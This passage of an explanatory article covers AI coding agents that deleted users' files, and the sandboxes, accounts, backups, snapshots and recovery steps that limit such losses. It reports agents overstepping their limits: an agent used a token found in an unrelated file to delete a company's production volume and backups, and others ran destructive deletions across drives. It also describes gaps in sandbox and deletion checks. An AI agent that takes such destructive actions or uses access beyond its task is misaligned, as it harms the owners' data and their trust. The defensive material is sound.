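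The usual workaround is the Windows Subsystem for Linux, or WSL 2, which runs Linux in a small virtual machine inside Windows. Bubblewrap can work there. But WSL normally makes the C: drive available at `/mnt/c` and lets Linux commands start Windows programs, including `powershell.exe`, so an agent in WSL without a sandbox can delete the user's Windows files almost as easily as one running directly in Windows. Turning off both features in WSL's settings file, `/etc/wsl.conf`, blocks those routes, but the project must then be stored in the Linux file system.

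Even where the sandbox works, Claude Code itself runs outside it and decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user's approval can let a command run without the sandbox. Anthropic says that in April it fixed a fault that let commands with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` option run outside the sandbox without the user's approval. Someone who relies on the sandbox overnight should set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, so that a command that fails inside it can't be rerun outside.

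### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

A separate Windows account is probably the simplest protection for someone who needs native PowerShell. The user creates a standard account for the agent, gives it access to the project folder and runs Claude Code under that account. Windows by default stops one standard account from opening another's profile, so the agent cannot reach the user's desktop, documents or downloads. If a malformed deletion command targets those folders, it fails with "access denied" errors.

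Folders outside the user profiles need separate protection, because Windows normally lets every signed-in account change and delete the contents of a folder created directly under `C:\`. Second drives are often set up the same way. The agent could still delete a photo collection in `C:\photos` or old projects on a D: drive, so the user has to remove its rights to those folders. The agent's account must also stay out of the Administrators group.

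A container packages a program with its own set of files and shows it only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic publishes a ready-made development container for Claude Code, which it says is meant to let the agent run unattended without approvals. On Windows, such containers normally run Linux, so a project that needs Windows tools or PowerShell scripts written for Windows may not build inside one. Sharing all of `C:\` with the container would bring back most of the original danger.

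A virtual machine can run a full copy of Windows, so PowerShell and every other Windows tool remain available. A command that empties its C: drive erases a simulated disk, which the owner can replace with a saved copy. The virtual machine takes up tens of gigabytes of storage and a good part of the computer's memory. Windows Home does not include Hyper-V, Microsoft's own virtual machine software.

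Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including on Windows. The first version ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, but Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out and kept the virtual machine only for the code that the agent executes. A virtual machine also uses resources when the user never asked for one. davidellett, in *[BUG] Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch*, complains that Anthropic's desktop app started one even for plain chat.

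Shared folders are the weak point of both containers and virtual machines, because deleting a file in a shared folder deletes the original. Cowork has a sharing mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. This closely fits Cook's problem, though the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it. A developer can avoid sharing folders by giving the virtual machine its own Git copy of the project and transferring only finished changes.

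| Option | Native PowerShell | What a bad deletion can still reach | Rough setup effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-checking hook | Yes | The project, and anything a script deletes | An afternoon, then occasional false refusals |
| Separate account | Yes | The project and any folder open to all accounts | An hour, plus a check of folder rights |
| Built-in sandbox in WSL 2 | No | The workspace | An hour or two, and moving the project to Linux |
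| Container | Usually no | The container and shared folders | An hour or two if the project builds on Linux |
| Virtual machine | Yes | The virtual machine and shared folders | Half a day, plus memory and disk space |

The times are estimates for a developer doing this for the first time. For Cook's way of working, a separate account plus a hook would have given the most protection for the least effort. The account would have kept the agent out of his personal folders even if the hook failed, and the hook would have caught some mistakes in folders the account could still change.

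### The checks that bypass mode kept

Claude Code already had something like the permanent stop that Cook wanted. In April, Matins (2026), a site of news briefs, reproduced release notes that mention a safety check for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at `/` (the Unix root directory), `$HOME` or other critical system directories. According to later notes from Anthropic, bypass mode stopped prompting users about protected paths but still prompted them before catastrophic removals, "as a safety net".

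A prompt is an odd safeguard in a mode people choose so they can leave the computer. Until 23 September, an agent that tried such a deletion overnight would have waited for an answer. That day, thirteen days before Cook's post, Anthropic changed this "dangerous rm" prompt in both bypass mode and auto mode. It now waits two minutes for an answer, then denies the command and gives the model a hint on how to rewrite it.

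The fix for deletions wrapped in `bash -c` or `sh -c` followed in version 2.1.288 in early October, but npm's stable release still lacked it when Windows Forum checked. A delay of a few weeks could matter a good deal because these checks change quickly. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates*, counted 103 changes, including seven security changes, in two releases on consecutive days in September.

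It is unclear whether the check covered PowerShell in October. The entries mention `rm`, `rmdir`, `bash -c` and `sh -c`, but not `Remove-Item`, cmd or PowerShell. The command names alone don't settle the question, because PowerShell accepts `rm` and `rmdir` as aliases for `Remove-Item`. But Anthropic usually names PowerShell when a change affects it, as in the 29 September entry that set a time limit for background "Bash and PowerShell commands", so the 2.1.288 fix was probably for Unix-style shells only.

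Claude Code was already checking some PowerShell paths by version 2.1.149, since that release repaired one of those checks. Releasebot lists a setting added in version 2.1.333 that controls a "PowerShell parser", so Claude Code was analysing the structure of PowerShell commands by December. Neither entry shows that a drive-root deletion through PowerShell would have triggered the older safety net on 6 October.

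If the press reports are right about bypass mode and PowerShell, the loss suggests a gap in the deletion check. The check may not have covered the command, a quoting fault or variable may have hidden the real target, or Cook's version may have been out of date. Cook could also have approved the prompt, but nothing in the reports suggests he did.

### Who should have prevented the loss

The case against Cook is that he reportedly chose a flag with "dangerously" in its name, on his main computer, although Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments. People made similar criticisms after earlier losses. When a user reported in December 2025 that Claude had deleted his home directory, a commenter in tamnd's thread, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, replied that the flag "does exactly what it says" and bypasses every guardrail. The same commenter never lets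 an agent delete anything on its own. After the loss of 48,000 files in September 2026, Fadilpašić summed up Reddit's reaction as "a classic case of FAFO", slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the consequences.

The commenter's description was out of date by October 2026, because bypass mode still ran hooks, deny rules and the check on dangerous `rm` commands. Anthropic had accepted that some deletions are too harmful to run even when the user has switched off the prompts. The remaining disagreement is about how far that protection should extend. A user who had read about it could reasonably have expected it to work in the shell that comes with Windows.

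The simplest form of Cook's demand, a fixed refusal to empty the drive that Windows is running from, would also interrupt almost no legitimate work, because hardly anyone needs an agent to do that. The GNU version of `rm`, standard on Linux, has long had a similar safeguard. It will not delete `/` recursively unless the user adds the option `--no-preserve-root`, and it requires this explicit confirmation even from someone who has every right to delete the drive.

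The better objection to Cook is that an agent program cannot completely block deletions by inspecting commands. It can refuse `Remove-Item C:\`, but a script can get around that check, and a quoting error may too. The operating system can reliably enforce a block, as Windows already does for most system files but not for the user's own files. Even if a block limited to "the operating system" had worked perfectly, Cook could still have lost his documents.

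Responsibility is also divided in the comparable OpenAI case, where Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, named both full access without a sandbox and the model's "honest mistake". Cook chose to run the agent without isolation and has accepted part of the blame. But isolating the agent is much harder on Windows, where Anthropic describes no built-in sandbox for Claude Code, than on a Mac. If Claude Code's check also left out PowerShell, Windows users had less protection from both the check and isolation, and only Anthropic could fix that for everyone.

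Anthropic later added a stricter limit, the setting `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, on 30 October. It applies in every permission mode, including bypass, but it would not have helped here because it covers the three tools Claude Code uses to write and edit files directly, and a deletion command sent to PowerShell uses none of them.

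## Keeping copies the agent cannot delete, and restoring from them

Hooks, separate accounts and sandboxes all leave the agent some files it can delete, even if they are only the files of the project it is working on. The owner therefore needs copies somewhere else. Cook had copies on his NAS, a separate device that a command aimed at the root of C: could not reach. The same command would have deleted a backup folder on C: along with everything else. According to Bliźniuk, the backup ran every night, so the copies were at most about a day old.

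Nobody has reported which of Synology's programs made the copies, or whether Cook's Windows account could also write to the folder that held them. The copies' survival shows only that this command did not reach the NAS, and another command might have.

### What could have reached the NAS

Windows can assign a drive letter, such as Z:, to a folder on a NAS, and programs then use the folder like a local disk. If the backups are in that folder and the user's account can change them, an agent running under the same account can too. Emptying `C:\` does not affect Z:, because each drive letter has its own root directory. But the lone backslash left by the quoting error refers to the root of the current drive, so an agent working on a project stored on Z: could delete everything on Z:, including the backups.

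After you remove the drive letter, a program can still open the folder by its network path, such as `\\nas\backup`, if Windows has a saved login for the NAS. The command `net use` lists the current connections, and `cmdkey /list` lists the saved logins.

A second disk inside the computer gives limited protection, because one command can delete files on both disks. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a loss in July 2026 at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, India. Claude Code was clearing a cache inside WSL when an unset variable turned the path into `/*`, which means everything under the Linux root directory. That included the Windows drives, so files on both C: and D: were deleted. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some historical sites.

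If Cook had synchronised his folders with the NAS instead of backing them up, the synchronisation program could have repeated the deletions there within minutes.

Saved credentials can be more dangerous than a writable backup folder because they may give an agent control of the backup system as well as access to its files. When a user deletes a backup task in Active Backup for Business, Synology's backup program for PCs, the program also deletes all the data that the task has stored, according to Synology's *Active Backup for Business Admin Guide for Windows PCs and Physical Servers* (2026). An agent that found the NAS administrator's password in a script could therefore destroy months of backups without opening the backup folder, perhaps while trying to tidy up old tasks.

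### Synchronisation, versioned backup and snapshots

Synchronisation keeps two folders the same. Synology (2023) describes it as keeping the latest version in real time, with the same file structure at both ends. When a file is deleted from one folder, the program therefore deletes it from the other.

A feature labelled "backup" may behave much like synchronisation. Synology Drive Client, which copies files from a computer to a NAS, offers a "backup task" that also removes files from the NAS when they are deleted on the computer, unless the user ticks "Keep locally deleted files on the remote backup destination folder". Synology's *How do I back up data on my computer* tells users to tick this option. Synology recommends the task's continuous mode because it helps to avoid data loss, which is true when a disk fails. For a mistaken deletion, however, continuous mode without that option is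 the worst combination, because the owner has almost no time to react before the NAS copy is deleted too.

A versioned backup keeps several dated states of the same files, and a retention policy determines when the program discards old ones. If the policy keeps versions only briefly, the backup can lose the deleted files too. Suppose a program makes hourly copies and keeps the latest 24. If an agent empties a project folder just after 18:00 on Friday and the computer stays on, none of the 24 versions will contain the project by Saturday evening. Synology's program can also keep daily, weekly and monthly versions for longer. An example in Synology's *Task List* keeps daily versions for three months, weekly ones for the next three and monthly ones for three more.

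A snapshot is a read-only record of a storage volume or shared folder at one moment. Synology's *Snapshot Replication* defines it as a copy stored in the same volume as the data. Taking one is quick and needs little space because the file system keeps the old blocks when someone changes or deletes a file. *Snapshot Replication* lists a minimum interval of five minutes and a maximum of 1,024 snapshots per shared folder, with lower limits on some models. 1,024 snapshots cover about three and a half days at five-minute intervals, or about six weeks at hourly intervals.

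Frequent snapshots do not make up for infrequent backups. A NAS snapshot records only the files already on the NAS. If the PC sends its files there only at night, snapshots taken every five minutes during the day all contain the previous night's copy.

An administrator can normally delete snapshots, but nobody can change or delete an immutable snapshot until its fixed protection period ends. Synology's *What is an immutable snapshot?* explains that nobody can delete the shared folder, volume or storage pool containing it during that period either. Synology recommends a period of 7 to 14 days. The owner cannot cancel the protection early, even if the NAS runs out of space.

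| Kind of copy on the NAS | After a file's deletion on the PC | If an agent has the NAS administrator's login | If the NAS burns or someone steals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised folder | The file disappears here too | The agent can delete it | Lost, but the PC still has the files |
| Versioned backup | Earlier versions keep the file | The agent can delete every version | Lost |
| Snapshot of the backup folder | The snapshot keeps the backed-up file | The agent can delete it | Lost |
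| Immutable snapshot of the backup folder | The snapshot keeps the backed-up file | The agent cannot delete it during the protection period | Lost |

### PocketOS, William Baude and Nick Davidov

PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, had backups in April 2026, but they were stored in the same place as the data. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing internet domains, but it also authorised deleting volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so one request deleted both the database and the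 backups.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He spent the Saturday helping car rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while customers arrived to collect cars.

Crane wrote his post before he knew the outcome. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab says the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in its web interface. His wording is milder than Crane's, but for more than a day the practical effect was the same. Railway's web dashboard already delayed deletions, and the company has since added a 48-hour delay before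 any deletion through its programming interface becomes final.

Neither the agent nor the customer could reach the copy that saved PocketOS, and customers could not rely on such a copy being available. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, another customer, who had erased data inside a database, cited the PocketOS rescue and asked for the same help. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios" because PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

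William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had a better result in November 2026 with Dropbox, an ordinary consumer service that synchronises folders through the internet. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) ("Claude deletes a university professor's syllabus"), he returned to a message in which Claude admitted that it had deleted files and not restored them. He had lost his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and his constitutional law notes from 2023. Claude suggested looking in Dropbox, and Baude recovered everything there.

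The files came back because Dropbox keeps a version history on its servers. Synchronisation alone would not have helped, since it copies deletions. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that this history was well outside Claude's reach. That is probably right, but Cross also notes that nobody has disclosed how Claude had access to the files. An agent that could use a browser already logged in to Dropbox might have been able to erase the history too.

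In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov came closer to a permanent loss when he asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary office files. It deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photographs covering 15 years. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes a screenshot in which the agent explains that its script ran `rm -rf` on what it had taken for a separate empty folder. The command bypassed the Mac's Trash, and Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* adds that iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already synchronised the deletion.

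Davidov also could not recover his files from Time Machine, Apple's backup program. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that it failed, while Particle.news reports that no Time Machine backup was available. Apple's support staff then directed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he watched tens of thousands of files return.

Both men found out quickly because the agent told them. A silent deletion would have been much more dangerous for these files. Few people open a folder of old family photographs every month, and the iCloud feature could not have restored the photographs after 30 days. A monthly version kept for a year covers that kind of loss better than hourly versions do.

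### How much work a nightly copy loses

Suppose a nightly backup starts at 02:00, the user works from 09:00 to 17:00, and the agent works 24 hours a day. The table shows the hours of work missing from the latest copy, first with the nightly backup and then with one that runs every hour on the hour.

| Time of deletion | Nightly: user's work | Nightly: agent's work | Hourly: user's work | Hourly: agent's work |
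|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 03:30 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10:30 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 13:30 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16:30 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 22:30 | 8 | 20.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01:30 | 8 | 23.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If a deletion is equally likely at any time of day, then with nightly backups it destroys an average of 4 hours and 20 minutes of the user's work and 12 hours of the agent's. Hourly backups reduce the average loss to 10 minutes of the user's work and 30 minutes of the agent's. They don't need 24 times the storage or network traffic, because after the first full backup Synology's program transfers only the blocks that have changed.

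Changing the time of the daily backup also helps. Synology's program can start a backup when the user locks the screen. If the user locks it at 17:00 and leaves the agent running, a deletion during the night destroys none of the user's own work, and the average loss falls from 4 hours and 20 minutes to 1 hour and 20 minutes. For someone like Cook, who reportedly left agents running for many hours, a copy made just before walking away is more useful than one made at 02:00.

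A missed backup can double the amount of work lost. Synology says its program cannot wake computers that use Modern Standby, a sleep mode common on newer laptops. If such a laptop sleeps through the 02:00 backup on Tuesday, a deletion at 17:00 that day erases 16 hours of the user's work, because the latest copy dates from early Monday.

It is unclear from Cook's reported 98% recovery what the other 2% was. On a drive holding 500 GB of data, it could be 10 GB. That might be part of a game anyone can download again, or more source code than one person writes in a lifetime.

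Developers can protect some of the work done between backups by committing it to Git often and pushing it to a server. A local repository is not enough, because it can be deleted along with the project. Cross notes that the deletion of 48,000 project files in September reportedly removed the local Git history as well. The server also needs a rule against overwriting existing history, since an agent that can push new work may otherwise be able to replace the old.

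### Setting up the copies in order

The steps below assume a developer with one Windows PC and a Synology NAS. A person should carry them out rather than the agent. In one of the losses Tom's Hardware covered, the agent wiped the user's profile during a backup task.

The NAS should control the backup. Synology's Active Backup for Business needs a NAS with a 64-bit x86 processor and a Btrfs volume, which rules out some cheaper models. The user installs a small program on the PC, which Synology calls an "agent", although it has nothing to do with AI. Choosing "Entire device" as the source includes Windows and installed programs in the backup. The PC sends its data through a dedicated network port, so it needs no drive letter for the backup folder. Synology's *Active Backup for Business Agent* explains that users with manager privileges set the schedule and retention in the console on the NAS.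 An AI agent with administrator rights on the PC could still remove the backup program and stop new copies, so the owner should turn on alerts for missed backups.

A stricter arrangement is for the NAS to fetch the files itself, so that the PC needs no login for the NAS. Synology's program can do this from a folder that the PC shares over the network, using Windows file sharing or the copying tool rsync. This method backs up only files, not a full Windows system, and the user has to choose multi-version mode because the other two modes keep only one version.

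The owner should manage the NAS through an administrator account whose password isn't stored anywhere on the PC, including in the browser, and log in to it from a phone or another computer. A second NAS account with no rights to the backup folder is enough for everyday files. Limiting the agent's Windows account, as described in the previous section, leaves fewer saved logins for the agent to find.

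The third step is to schedule a daily immutable snapshot of the backup folder for after the backup normally finishes, with a protection period of 14 days. If someone deletes the backup task, the snapshot still holds its data. The snapshots use extra disk space because the NAS has to keep blocks that the retention policy would otherwise have freed.

All of these copies are still on one device. Synology advises the 3-2-1 rule, which it describes as three backups, two of them on different storage media and one off site. Synology's Hyper Backup program can send a copy to a cloud service or a second NAS elsewhere. The CyberSec Guru recommends a longer version, 3-2-1-1-0, which adds one offline or immutable copy and requires recovery tests to finish with zero errors. After its loss, the Mythic Society bought a NAS and began keeping tapes at another site, for a total of 1.5 million rupees, or about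 $18,000.

The last step is a test restore. Synology's program can test backups automatically by starting them in a virtual machine and recording a video, but its guide describes this feature only for server backups, so the owner of a PC has to test by hand. A reasonable test is to restore one recent folder and one old folder to a new location, then open several files from each, because a file can be empty or damaged even when its name is listed correctly.

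The owner should also create the bootable USB drive used for a full restore and try starting the PC from it. Synology's tool for creating the drive has to run on a computer with the same Windows version, language, region settings and drivers as the one to be restored, so it is easiest to use the PC itself before anything goes wrong.

### Steps after a deletion

If files are still disappearing, stopping the deletion comes before everything else, even the photograph of the screen. Interrupting the agent may stop the model without stopping a command it has already started. In the following line, the number stands for the process ID of the agent program:

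```
taskkill /PID 1234 /T /F
```

The `/T` switch also ends the child processes, the programs that the agent program started. But looking up the ID takes time. The command that emptied Aleksey_Nm's D: drive deleted about 210,000 files in roughly 40 seconds, and at that rate it would delete more than 50,000 during a ten-second search. Holding down the power button requires no search and also stops any process that has become detached from the agent program.

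The agent may be unable to stop the damage. The CyberSec Guru reports that during the Mythic Society's data loss, Claude Code noticed files vanishing and tried to stop the deletion. The safety classifier blocked its attempts twice, apparently because it classified them as interference with running work. The deletion lasted about four minutes, until the project's director shut down WSL with `wsl --shutdown`.

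The computer should then stay off. If the lost files were in a synchronised folder, the owner should pause synchronisation on every other computer, then use one of them to check the service's deleted files and version history. If the agent used a password or token, the owner should cancel it before starting any agent again.

The owner should copy the disk and save the logs before restoring anything. Restoring to the damaged disk could overwrite the logs and any files too new to be in the backup.

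It is safest to restore to a different disk. Synology's restoration portal lets the owner choose a version and download individual files to another computer. An hourly backup that ran during the deletion may contain only half the files, so the newest version is not always the right one. The NTFS change journal records the time of the first deletion, which can be used to identify the last complete version. Copying 1 TB takes at least two and a half hours from the NAS over a typical gigabit network, and about 22 hours from an off-site copy over a 100-megabit internet connection.

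If the deletion reached only personal folders, restoring them is enough. If Windows does not start, or many programs no longer work, the owner can either restore the entire device or install Windows from scratch on the new disk. A full restore is quicker and brings back every program and setting, but it also brings back any faulty clean-up script the agent wrote before the backup, along with the permission settings that let the script run. A clean installation takes longer but leaves these behind, as long as the owner copies back only documents and checked project files.

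### Undelete tools and TRIM

Undelete tools are for files that aren't in any backup. They work because deleting a file normally changes only the file system's records. NTFS marks the file's entry in its index as unused and the file's storage blocks as free, but leaves the contents in place. On a hard disk, the contents usually remain readable until Windows overwrites them. A tool can read the old entry, find the blocks and copy them to another disk. Large files are harder to recover intact, because a single overwritten block can damage them.

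Solid-state drives store data in flash memory, which they cannot overwrite in place, so they have to erase a whole group of cells before reusing it. Erasing is slow, so after a deletion Windows sends the drive a TRIM command listing the addresses that no longer hold needed data, which lets the drive clear them in advance. Many drives return zeros for those addresses as soon as they have processed the command, even if they have not yet erased the cells.

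The Mythic Society's project director tried the recovery programs Recuva and EaseUS on a solid-state drive. The programs listed the names of the deleted files, but the contents were all zeros. The CyberSec Guru concludes that the drive had physically erased the data during the four-minute deletion. The drive may only have stopped returning the data, but an undelete tool would read zeros in either case.

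In *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS*, the user correctly recovered files to another drive, but he found that about 95% of the permanently deleted documents had been partly overwritten and that much of his code consisted of zeros. The zeros are consistent with TRIM on a solid-state drive, though he does not say what kind of drive he had. The computer kept running for hours while he was on a plane, which could explain the overwriting.

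Some deleted files can survive TRIM. NTFS stores very small files, up to several hundred bytes, inside the index, where TRIM does not reach them, so a short settings file may survive when every photograph is gone. Some external solid-state drives never receive TRIM commands because the USB adapter does not pass them on. Running `fsutil behavior query DisableDeleteNotify` displays 0 if Windows sends TRIM commands and 1 if it does not. Many recovery programs list file names for free but charge to recover the files, so it is worth previewing several files before paying.
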